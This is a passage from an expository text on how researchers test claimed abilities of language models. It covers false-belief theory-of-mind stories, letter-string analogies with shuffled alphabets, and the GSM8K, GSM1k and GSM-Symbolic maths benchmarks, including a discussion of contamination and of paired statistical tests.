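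How the failures were found also matters, since even a reliable model fails sometimes and someone could publish only its failures. Ullman says he doesn't list every case he tried, and his eight stories come from two originals, so they aren't eight independent results. But the failures don't look like random slips, because after several quite different changes the model gave the particular wrong answer that the script predicts, with high probability.

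These results are consistent with the narrower claim that the model usually answers ordinary false-belief stories correctly. The model's failures on Ullman's stories are evidence against an explanation of those correct answers, and against extending the claim to stories in which the character has another way of knowing the truth.

### Kosinski's controls

Kosinski objected that Ullman had selected two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures don't show what proportion of tasks a model can solve. The second point is right, but Ullman's argument is mainly about how the model solves them, and chosen examples can be useful evidence for that. Kosinski's better reply was to add true-belief controls to all 40 tasks. These are stories with a small change that makes the character's belief correct.

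In the bag stories, Sam looks inside before reading the label, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. In the cat stories, John watches the move, Mark tells him about it, or Mark takes the cat out and puts it back in the same place. Each task has eight stories, including the swapped versions, with two questions about each. A model must answer all 16 questions correctly to solve the task.

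The strict scoring is justified because a model that ignored beliefs and always reported the true contents of the bag would still get 14 of the 16 questions right, or 88%. The character's belief is true in six of the eight stories. Under the strict scoring, that model would solve no tasks, and neither would one that always repeated the label.

The main result of the version published in *PNAS* in 2024 is that GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, including 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks. Kosinski compares this score with the performance of six-year-olds in earlier studies, but the comparison is rough because those studies generally scored children less strictly. If GPT-4's mistakes were scattered at random, solving 75% of the tasks would mean getting about 98% of the individual questions right.

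GPT-3-davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 60% after Kosinski revised the stories on reviewers' advice, and to 20% after he added the controls. He treats the second drop as a sign that the older model relied on superficial patterns. It may have, but stricter scoring alone could produce a drop this large. The controls raised the number of questions in a task from four to 16, all of which the model had to answer correctly. A model that made random errors and solved 60% of the four-question tasks would solve only 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the 16-question tasks. The score on each kind of control is better evidence of a shortcut than the share of tasks solved.

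Two other results are more favorable to GPT-4. In the story with the cousin, which closely resembles Ullman's story about the friend, it answered "popcorn" 99.6% of the time. Kosinski also revealed the original story one sentence at a time and asked what Sam believed after each. GPT-4 began with popcorn, moved towards chocolate when the label appeared, and settled firmly on chocolate only after the sentence saying that Sam hadn't looked inside. A model that simply repeated the label would probably have settled on chocolate as soon as the label appeared, but this test used only one story.

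None of the controls used a transparent container. Kosinski responds to Ullman's transparent-bag task by suggesting that the model may not understand transparency. He compares the task to an intelligence test that underprivileged children failed because they didn't know what a regatta was. Understanding transparency may be an auxiliary demand, meaning one separate from the ability being tested. The same defence comes up in the debate over letter-string analogies.

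### Seeing through a bag and knowing what is in it

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's alterations to Kosinski's stories more systematically. When the containers in the unexpected-contents task were transparent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered correctly 18.8% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice between the two items. The failure Ullman found was therefore not limited to the popcorn story, and it also occurred in GPT-4.

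In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which step the models were missing. They spelled out one inference at a time in 14 of these stories and asked each model for 20 answers per story.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
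| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She recognises what the label says instead | not tested | 27% |
| She visualises what is inside instead | not tested | 56% |

Explaining transparency made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion, at least for these models. Saying that the character looked at the container helped somewhat, and saying that she recognised the contents raised GPT-4 to about its usual level. Pi and colleagues later added the controls in the last two rows, which show that the extra sentence's length, or its mention of a mental state, accounts for only part of the gain.

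These results count against the simplest version of the script, since GPT-4 could disregard the label when told what the character had recognised. But the phrase "recognises what is inside" nearly gives the answer away. The missing step is the inference that a person who looks at something in plain view knows it is there. Pi and colleagues point out that this inference is arguably part of theory of mind, so it would be generous to call it an auxiliary demand. They conclude that the models did something more sophisticated than matching patterns, but less robust than what people do.

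### How people do on the altered stories

The phrase "trivial alterations" in Ullman's title implies that people find the changes easy. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. Both people and models made almost no mistakes on standard false-belief stories and on new ones with the same logic. GPT models again did badly on alterations like Ullman's, but the 757 people who took part also failed on half of them.

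This weakens Ullman's argument considerably. In the Bayesian example, a failure was strong evidence for the script because a reader who tracks beliefs would almost always pass. That assumption seems wrong for half of the alterations. Adults make these mistakes even though they have a theory of mind, so the same mistakes alone can't show that a model has none.

People and models may fail for different reasons. Strachan and colleagues suggest that both may stick to a familiar script or overlook physical facts such as transparency, but their test can't distinguish between these explanations. People also skim, which may be why online workers did much worse than linguists on the HANS sentence pairs. It would be better to compare people and models on each altered story separately, and to ask people who answered wrongly to explain their answers. Stories that nearly everyone gets right but a model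 gets wrong would then count against the model as much as Ullman thinks all eight do.

### Newer models

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), Hu, Sosa and Ullman himself review models' successes on many of the standard tests and conclude that models can pass tasks designed to evaluate theory of mind in humans.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which reason at length before answering, on new stories based on each of Ullman's changes. The models mostly passed all four label stories, including the one with a transparent box, and always passed the story about the phone call. Claude did noticeably worse on the label stories when its reasoning was switched off.

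Nearly all the models failed two of the transfer stories. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while Adu is out. In the other, Adu puts the flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. GPT-5 got half marks on the first story, and every other score on the two stories was zero. The models said Adu would look in the old place, though he should be able to see the flower when he walks in.

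As of January 2026, leading models had mostly stopped failing Ullman's label stories but still failed two of his transfer stories. GPT-5 and the other models tested are no longer the newest, and we can't infer from these results how their successors would do.

De Haan and colleagues think that the two hard stories require the reader to picture the scene. This may be the same gap that Pi and colleagues found. The phone call story states that Adu knows about the move, while in the two hard stories the reader has to infer this from his entering the room. A crude script can't be the whole explanation, since it would fail the phone call story as well. Still, Claude called the chest story a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning before giving the wrong answer, which suggests that the familiar plot had some influence.

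The wording may also have contributed to the failure. In Ullman's version of the story with the chest, John looks around the room after coming in. The new version leaves this out but still says that Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away". A reader could reasonably infer that Adu hasn't noticed the flower yet and answer "the chest". There was only one story for each alteration and no human comparison group, so it's hard to tell how much of the failure is due to the models. De Haan and colleagues didn't score the story about the person who moved the object.

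Larger sets of stories suggest a similar problem. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores that Kim, Sclar and colleagues collected in 2025 on a reworded set of stories like the one about John and the cat. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. o3-mini at its highest effort scored 99.5% and 28.5%. A model that always answered as if the character were mistaken would score 100% and 0%, so both models were heavily biased toward that answer. The older GPT-4o had the opposite bias, scoring 38.5% on false-belief questions and 80.5% on true-belief ones.

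On BigToM, a set of stories generated by AI, the same models scored between 95% and 99%. A researcher who used only BigToM would have missed the problem. Generating stories automatically makes it easy to test a model on many of them, but the model may still be able to answer correctly by using a shortcut instead of tracking beliefs. Kim and colleagues also had to correct errors in the generated stories before using them.

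*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) also points out that researchers in this area often draw conclusions about language models in general from only a few closed commercial ones. It used 41 models whose weights are public.

### Published counterexamples and later successes

Ullman declined to publish a program to generate altered stories, because developers could train on its output and a model could then pass without anyone knowing what it had learned. In a footnote he apologised because his own paper would probably cause later researchers the same problem. His eight stories have been public since February 2023, so a recent model that passes them may have been trained on the answers.

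Changing the characters and objects does little to rule out contamination. The story about Adu's flower follows the one about John's cat almost sentence by sentence, so a model could adapt a remembered answer. Contamination is a poor explanation for failures, however. Three years of public discussion evidently hadn't taught the models the answers to the two transfer stories, so in this respect their failures on those stories are easier to interpret than their successes on the label stories.

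In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter responding to Kosinski's article, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suspect that developers trained newer models directly on false-belief tasks. They suggest that a model would show signs of this training if it attributed a false belief to someone looking at a transparent container. This would be weak evidence, because the model might have picked up the same habit from ordinary text about the classic stories, or might fail to connect looking with knowing. More usefully, they also ask for tasks that differ from the published ones in their whole pattern, as well as in their names and objects.

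Kosinski argues that if a model passes theory-of-mind tests, either the tests measure theory of mind and the model has it, or they don't and psychologists should reconsider what they have been measuring in children. Ullman replies that a test can be valid for children but not for machines, because what we conclude from an answer depends on what we know about how it was produced. For example, it is rude to ignore a person who wishes us a nice day, but not a recorded voice that says the same words. Children have read far less than a language model, so they are much less likely to have learned the answers from thousands of similar stories.

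This argument seems right, and it explains why passing one story is better evidence that a child tracks beliefs than that a model does. But it can't justify doubts that no test result could remove. If a model passed new kinds of stories that people also find easy, with equal numbers of true and false beliefs, anyone who still denied that it tracks beliefs would need to name a shortcut that could produce those answers.

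## Solving letter-string analogies

Kosinski suggested that models failed the story about the transparent bag because they didn't understand transparency, rather than because they couldn't track beliefs. In a dispute over letter puzzles, researchers defended a model in a similar way, but this time they tested the defence by giving the model a tool for the skill it supposedly lacked.

### The puzzles and the claim

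A letter-string analogy shows how one string of letters changes and asks for the same change to another string. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter has moved one place along the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in the 1980s to study analogy using problems that require very little background knowledge. The puzzles have no single correct answer, and i j k e also fits a rule ("replace the last letter with e"), but the researchers in this dispute count only the more abstract answer as right.

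Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a new set of these puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. The puzzles used six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence or sorting it. In the harder puzzles, the second string also differed in form from the first, with features such as numbers, doubled letters or a reversed sequence. Some puzzles combined three such differences.

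GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times the students' odds, mainly because it did better on the simplest puzzles. GPT-3 also beat 40 students on grids of digits modelled on Raven's matrices, a well-known intelligence test, though students were better at matching stories with the same causal structure. The paper, published in a journal in 2023, concluded that GPT-3 had acquired the ability to solve a broad range of analogy problems "zero-shot", meaning without training on the task.

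### Keeping the rule and changing the alphabet

The rival explanation is that GPT-3's training data contained the alphabet, and probably puzzles like these, many times. Webb and colleagues acknowledged during peer review that several web pages discuss letter-string analogies.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, proposed a general way to test for this, using counterfactual versions of tasks that keep the procedure but change a condition people normally take for granted. One task was addition in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 25 + 36 is 62 instead of 61, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. Another task used altered chess openings. A model that has learned a general procedure should do about as well under the new condition, while one that relies on familiar examples should do worse. GPT-4 and the other models beat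 random guessing on most of the altered tasks, but the researchers concluded that the models' abilities depended at least partly on the usual conditions.

The background condition for letter strings is the order of the alphabet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled the letters and printed the new order at the top of each puzzle. Their alphabet begins with x y l k w b f z t n and ends with p d i c s e.

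Suppose that in this alphabet b f z t becomes b f z n, and the question is what p d i c becomes. Only the last letter of the example changes, from t to n. In the list, n comes immediately after t, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s. A model that recognised the kind of puzzle but used the ordinary alphabet would answer p d i d. One that took the rule to be "replace the last letter with n" would answer p d i n.

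Hodel and West also made some steps two letters long. The table gives GPT-3's results with both modifications. The examples use the ordinary alphabet and one-letter steps for easier reading.

| Kind of change | Example | GPT-3 on the modified puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e | below 10% |
| Replace the last letter with its successor | a b c d → a b c e | below 10% |
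| Replace the first letter with its predecessor | b c d e → a c d e | below 10% |
| Fix the sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e | below 10% |
| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d e → a b c d e | similar to the original puzzles |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e | similar to the original puzzles |

The last two kinds can be solved by deleting or rearranging letters already there, whereas the other four require a new letter from the alphabet. So GPT-3 could handle a strange-looking prompt but struggled with the unfamiliar order. The longer steps also lowered its accuracy on most kinds of puzzle, even in the ordinary alphabet.

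Before testing people, Hodel and West showed Webb GPT-3's failures on the modified puzzles. Webb expected people to find these puzzles much harder than the originals too, but the 121 students Hodel and West tested did about as well on both.

### Accuracy as the alphabet becomes less familiar

In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested people and GPT models on puzzles using alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved and alphabets made of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy hardly changed from one alphabet to another, but the models' accuracy fell when letters were moved and dropped sharply again with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%.

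Some answers marked wrong, such as i j k e, followed a defensible rule. In samples of errors, Lewis and Mitchell found that 39% of people's errors did so, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Counting those answers as right would raise accuracy to roughly 85% for people, 57% for GPT-4 and 52% for GPT-3, so strict marking doesn't explain the gap between people and the models.

The contrast is much weaker on harder puzzles. In their extended study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell recruited 263 people and included puzzles whose second string differed in form. With one difference, people averaged 36% and did substantially worse with symbols than with letters. With three differences, they averaged 26%. People can apply a simple rule to a new alphabet, but this study gives little reason to think they can do the same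 with a complicated rule.

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) used simpler puzzles and newer models. They tested 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine and 55 runs of each model on five puzzles in each of three alphabets.

| | Ordinary alphabet | Greek alphabet | List of symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
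| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The comparison with children helps separate how good a solver is from how well the skill carries over to other alphabets. GPT-4o was far better than the children in the ordinary alphabet and clearly worse than them with symbols, while the children did about equally well with all three alphabets. The test conditions differed, however, because people saw Greek letters while the models read their names ("alpha", "beta"). The researchers also capped the models' answers at ten tokens, or pieces of text, which left no room for written reasoning.

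### Whether the model understood the new order

A model might fail a task because it did not understand the altered condition, so *Reasoning or Reciting?* paired its tasks with a comprehension check, an easier question about the condition itself. For base 9, the question might be which number follows 28 (the answer is 30).

Lewis and Mitchell asked the models which letter came after or before a given letter in each alphabet. GPT-4 was right at least 93% of the time in every condition, including for letters that had moved. GPT-3.5 was much less reliable. When two letters had swapped places, it found the preceding letter in only 49% of cases involving a moved letter, so its failures on puzzles that needed that step are weak evidence about its ability to make analogies. Hodel and West's check was more lenient. They accepted that GPT-3 could process the changes if its accuracy was at least 30%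 of its original level, and it fell below that threshold on one kind of puzzle.

As a check, Stevenson and colleagues asked models for the letters one and two places away from a given letter. Claude 3.5 did well on this check in all three alphabets, although its accuracy on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%. Llama did badly on the symbol version of the check, so its 27% on the symbol puzzles may largely reflect trouble finding nearby symbols in the list.

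### The counting defence

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, which Webb and colleagues (2025) later published in a journal with additional tests. They argued that a shuffled alphabet adds an auxiliary demand. To see how far apart two letters are, the solver must work out their positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models are bad at counting. If counting was the obstacle, a model that could count by other means should solve the puzzles.

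When GPT-4 could write and run computer code, its accuracy on letter-string puzzles using Hodel and West's alphabet was not significantly different from that of 196 people. It was not told to use code or how to approach the puzzles. Without code, GPT-4 got 21.7% right.

In this first comparison, access to code wasn't the only difference, because the researchers had told ordinary GPT-4 to give only its answer, while the version with code could explain its reasoning at length. The journal version of the paper addresses this reasonably well. Letting ordinary GPT-4 reason in words helped somewhat, but it still did much worse than both people and the version with code. When the researchers told the version with code not to run any, it scored 22.5%, about the same as ordinary GPT-4. Contamination is also an unlikely explanation, since the version with code did about equally well on a newly shuffled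 alphabet.

"Human level" was not especially high, though. The preprint's error counts imply that GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 puzzles, or 58%. With so few puzzles, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so a modest difference between GPT-4 and people, in either direction, could have gone undetected.

The counting explanation accounts for only some of the errors. With steps of one letter, GPT-4 with code solved 28 of the 30 puzzles that asked it to extend a sequence or find a successor or predecessor. With steps of two, it solved only one of ten extension puzzles, the one where it used code to measure the step. In the other nine it wrongly assumed the step was one letter. But it also failed all 20 puzzles that required fixing a sequence and 14 of the 20 that required sorting one. In 22 of those 34 failures, its answer followed a defensible alternative rule. Neither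 counting nor strict marking obviously explains the other 12.

### What the code contributed

Lewis and Mitchell deny that the puzzles require counting. A solver can see that n comes after t without knowing that they are the tenth and ninth letters. They add that Hofstadter designed the puzzles to avoid arithmetic, and that GPT-4 could find the next letter, since it scored nearly perfectly on the comprehension checks.

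In the example above, a solver first has to notice that n follows t, then find the letter that follows c. However, the comprehension check tests only the second step, because it specifies the relation ("the next letter"). Webb and colleagues tested the first step separately by asking GPT-4 for the interval between two letters of the shuffled alphabet. For intervals between −2 and 2, it was right 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing within that range. The two results are compatible, although they come from different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets. GPT-4 could apply a named relation but was very poor at identifying one from an example.

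It's hard to call that second weakness auxiliary, because recognising that t and n stand in the same relation as c and s is most of what it means to see this analogy. If a person couldn't do it with the alphabet in front of them, we would probably say they hadn't understood the puzzle.

Webb and colleagues write that GPT-4 used code only to convert letters into positions, but in the transcript they publish, code also applied the rule that produced the answer. In the puzzle, q a h v becomes q a h m, and GPT-4 has to change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote code that turned the first two strings into 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17 (the code counts from zero). It then wrote in words that only the last number had changed, from 15 to 17, and wrote more code that found the position of f, added two and looked up the letter there, which is t.

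GPT-4 still chose to number the letters, worked out the rule from the numbers and wrote the instructions for applying it. The code supplied exact lookup and addition, a much smaller contribution than solving the puzzle. People in these experiments could look along the printed alphabet, which may have given them much of the help that the code gave GPT-4.

But numbering the letters also turned an unfamiliar relation between them into a difference of two between numbers, and number sequences are common in training data. Webb and colleagues accept that GPT-4 converted the puzzles into a familiar format, and compare this to how people solve hard problems by finding a better way to represent them. That seems a fair description of a useful ability, but this ability differs from finding the relation directly in a new alphabet, as the children in Stevenson's study appeared to do.

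A simpler test would print each letter's position beside it and forbid code. If accuracy then rose to the human level, locating the letters would have been the main obstacle. If accuracy stayed low, the model would also be struggling to find or apply the rule.

The experiment with code therefore undermines the argument that GPT-4's failures show a general inability to reason by analogy. It doesn't support the original claim about GPT-3, because that claim was about a model without tools.

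### Evidence from other puzzles

Lewis and Mitchell found another failure that counting can't explain. In the original digit grids, the missing entry was always at the bottom right. When they moved it to a random position, which leaves the rules of the grid unchanged, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. In a comprehension check, GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine cases. One possible explanation is that a language model generates text by continuing it, so when the gap is at the end, it can simply continue the pattern. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, so it wasn't relying on familiar digits.

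The best evidence for Webb and colleagues' claim comes from puzzles that their critics left out. In one example, a b c becomes a b d, and the solver has to change "cold cool warm" in the same way, giving "cold cool hot". GPT-3 did well on these puzzles, though less consistently on some kinds of change, and it is unlikely to have seen them before. Reciting the alphabet would not produce "hot", so GPT-3 had at least some ability to transfer the idea of a next step from letters to words.

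Research on models' internal workings also counts against pure recitation. *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025), which Webb co-authored, describes components that convert words or symbols into abstract variables based on how they relate to one another. Later components continue the pattern over those variables and convert the result back into words or symbols. But a model with such a mechanism could still use it unreliably when the relation depends on an unfamiliar list.

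### Newer models

De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated parts of the original study with Mixtral-8x7B, a model with public weights, in their replication *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They confirmed the original result on the digit grids, which shows that the finding wasn't peculiar to GPT-3. Because they used the original materials, their replication can't show what happens when the alphabet changes.

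It is an open question how well current reasoning models would do on the reordered alphabets. Lewis and Mitchell left such models for later work, and Stevenson's main comparison used models from 2024 that had to answer immediately. *I-RAVEN-X* (2025) tests reasoning models on analogies, but with puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices. A model that can number the letters in its reasoning before it answers, or run code, should have much less trouble with counting than GPT-4 did.

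Anyone repeating the experiment should shuffle a new alphabet, but a model might still have learned from the published exchange to number the letters first.

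## Solving school mathematics problems

A model can fail a school mathematics problem because it is bad at adding, just as it can fail a letter-string puzzle because it is bad at counting. Researchers have paid much more attention to the arithmetic failures because they came to treat scores on one collection of school problems as a standard measure of mathematical reasoning.

### The claim and its rivals

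*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K), a collection of about 8,500 word problems that require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Of these, 1,319 are for testing. One problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends twice a week. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52, or 624. The largest models of 2021 did badly on these problems, but by mid-2024 the best models got more than 95% right.

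The claim is that a model with a high score can reason mathematically, meaning it can at least work out which calculations a new problem needs. The score could instead come from contamination, since the problems and their solutions have been online since 2021. In that case, the model should do worse on unpublished problems of the same difficulty. The model may also recognise a familiar kind of wording and copy the steps that usually go with it. Its answers should then change when someone edits the text without changing the mathematics.

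### New problems of the same difficulty

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write a new problem set, GSM1k, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a similar number of steps. Other people solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers dropped any problem where the solver's answer differed from the intended one. This step and a quality audit cut the set from 2,108 problems to 1,375. The answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than those in GSM8K, so the researchers discarded another 170 problems to make the sizes match.

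Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways that the two sets were alike and equally hard. They showed 19 people groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k. People picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both sets. This last check is weak if the models solved very few problems of either kind, which seems likely given their age.

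The worst-affected models scored about 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every model size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no difference. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems also tended to have larger drops in score, as we would expect if they had seen those problems in training, though the relationship was loose (r² = 0.36).

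Contamination probably inflated some scores by a few points, but it can't account for most of the correct answers. Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy fell by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, and it can't have memorised the answers because the problems were written after it was trained.

A model that does equally well on both sets may still have trained on GSM8K. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score showed no sign of falling on GSM1k, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company removed the test problems from only that model's training data. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen some of the answers. They kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025, so current models may have seen it.

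### From a problem to a template

GSM1k shows whether a model can solve other problems, but not how a small change to the same problem affects its answer. The Apple study *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. A program fills in the blanks and calculates the new answer.

In one of the problems, a child has some building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the number of toys to a given total, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. If x, y and z are the numbers of blocks, animals and rings, the answer is

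total − (x + y + z)

The last column below is an invented version that fits the template's ranges.

| Quantity | Original problem | Range in the template | A new version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building blocks (x) | 31 | 5 to 100 | 47 |
| Stuffed animals (y) | 8 | 5 to 100 | 68 |
| Stacking rings (z) | 9 | 5 to 100 | 29 |
| Total | 62 | 100 to 500 | 281 |
| Bouncy balls (answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 | 137 |

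A model that has only memorized 14 as the answer to 62 minus 48 will fail when the problem is changed to 281 minus 144, which a model that has learned the method should solve just as readily.

The researchers generated 50 versions of each template, making 50 test sets of 100 problems each, and tested 25 models. Each prompt began with eight worked examples. Some of the results are shown below as percentages of correct answers. The figure after "±" is the standard deviation across the 50 sets, which measures how much the scores vary.

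| Model | Original 100 problems | New versions | New versions with an irrelevant clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 ± 1.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 ± 1.8 | 77.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 ± 3.4 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 ± 3.0 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 ± 2.9 | 18.0 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 ± 3.6 | 11.2 |

Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as a sign that language models don't reason logically but try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

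### How much variation to expect by chance

Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that a model's score differed so much from one set to another when the steps were the same. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst sets were around 15 points apart. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reply that this is normal for a model that sometimes makes mistakes in arithmetic. If a model has a probability p of solving each of N problems, the standard deviation of its score, in percentage points, is

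100 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

For p = 0.82 and N = 100, that is 3.8 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets would typically be about 17 points apart. The formula also explains another of the Apple results. When the researchers made the problems harder by adding conditions, such as a further price change in a question about a phone call, the scores varied more as well as falling. The quantity p(1 − p) grows as p falls towards one half, so more variation is what we'd expect whatever the model is doing. (Planning puzzles, whose difficulty researchers can adjust, are a better test of what happens as problems get harder.)

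The score on the original problems is also uncertain, because there are only 100 of them. For Phi-3.5-mini's 88%, the usual 95% interval runs from about 80% to 93%, which includes its 82.1% on the new versions. Using a standard test for comparing two proportions, Ivanova and colleagues found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. When they took one model from each of seven families, they found weak evidence of a general decline. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, was 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest.

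Mirzadeh and colleagues reported significant differences for nearly all the models in one of their analyses, but their test treated the score on the original problems as exact. They now accept that their results aren't significant under their critics' assumptions, though they don't think more statistical testing would add much to the paper's main point.

Two of the four significant differences that the critics found also depend on figures that look like copying errors. The results table in *GSM-Symbolic* lists the same score (74.6%) and standard deviation on the new problems for both versions of Llama 3 8B, although they got 61% and 74% of the originals right, so the first version appears to improve by nearly 14 points. The two versions of Gemma 7B also share a score, 25.6%, although they got 50% and 33% of the originals right, so the first version's apparent fall of 24 points is doubtful.

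The critics' test wrongly treats the original and new problems as unrelated samples, when each set of 100 new problems contains one version of every original. A rough way to use this pairing is to treat the original problems as a 51st set and check whether their score stands out from the other 50. Phi-3.5-mini's original score is 1.7 standard deviations above its average on the new sets, which is unremarkable. Gemma 2 9B's is 2.6 above and Phi-2's is 3.3 above, which would rarely happen by chance. GPT-4o's is almost exactly equal to its average.

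### Comparing each problem with its edited version

When each edited problem has an original, comparing results pair by pair is usually much more sensitive than comparing totals. Suppose a model attempts 200 problems, each in its original form and again after an edit that should make no difference.

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right before | 136 | 14 |
| Wrong before | 4 | 46 |

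The model's score falls from 150 to 140, or by 5 percentage points. The 182 problems with the same result both times tell us nothing about the direction of the change, so the test uses only the other 18. If the edit has no effect, each of these is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of 14 or more heads in 18 tosses is

(3,060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1) / 2¹⁸ = 4,048 / 262,144 ≈ 0.015

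where the five numbers on the left count the ways of getting 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18 heads. An equally uneven split in the other direction would also have been surprising, so we double this and get a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. A test that ignored the pairing and compared 150 out of 200 with 140 out of 200 would give a p-value of about 0.26, and the tester would probably conclude that nothing had happened.

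The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect. In this example, the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 1 point to 9 points, so the edit's effect could be trivial or serious.

The calculation also assumes that the problems are independent of one another, which versions of the same template are not. A model that misunderstands the question about toys may get all 50 versions wrong, so 5,000 problems from 100 templates provide much less information than 5,000 separate problems. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, dealt with this by giving each template its own level of difficulty. Their statistical model is

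log(P / (1 − P)) = aₜ + bV

where P is the probability of a correct answer, aₜ is how easy template t is, and V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original. If b is below zero, the model does worse on new versions. To find out how uncertain b was, they drew 2,000 random samples of whole templates and recalculated it each time.

A rerun of 20 of the Apple study's models found a significant change in the scores of eight. Gemma 7B, with its suspicious 24-point fall, was not among them. The other 12 models may still have done slightly worse on new versions of the problems, since 100 templates are too few to reliably detect a fall of a point or two.

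### Whether larger numbers made the sums harder

The toy template can't produce the original problem, because its totals start at 100 and its answers at 85, while the original total and answer were 62 and 14. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often Phi-3.5-mini made mistakes in simple additions of various sizes and used the results to estimate its success on this template. They predicted that it would do all three sums correctly 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges closer to the original values. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's overall fall of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the predicted difference was less than one point. This was one template, so by itself it doesn't show that the whole test was harder.

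Długosz and colleagues checked the full set and found that its numbers were indeed larger on the whole. They measured the size of the numbers in a problem by adding up their base-10 logarithms:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

The toy problem's original numbers (31, 8, 9 and 62) give a γ of 5.1, and the numbers in the invented version (47, 68, 29 and 281) give 7.4. The researchers added γ to their statistical model to separate the effect of larger numbers from any other effect of the new versions. With γ included, the remaining effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models whose results had changed significantly.

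Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered and dismissed this possibility, because two of the models they tested could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. But those were among the better small models, and adding two numbers on their own may be easier than adding them within a word problem.

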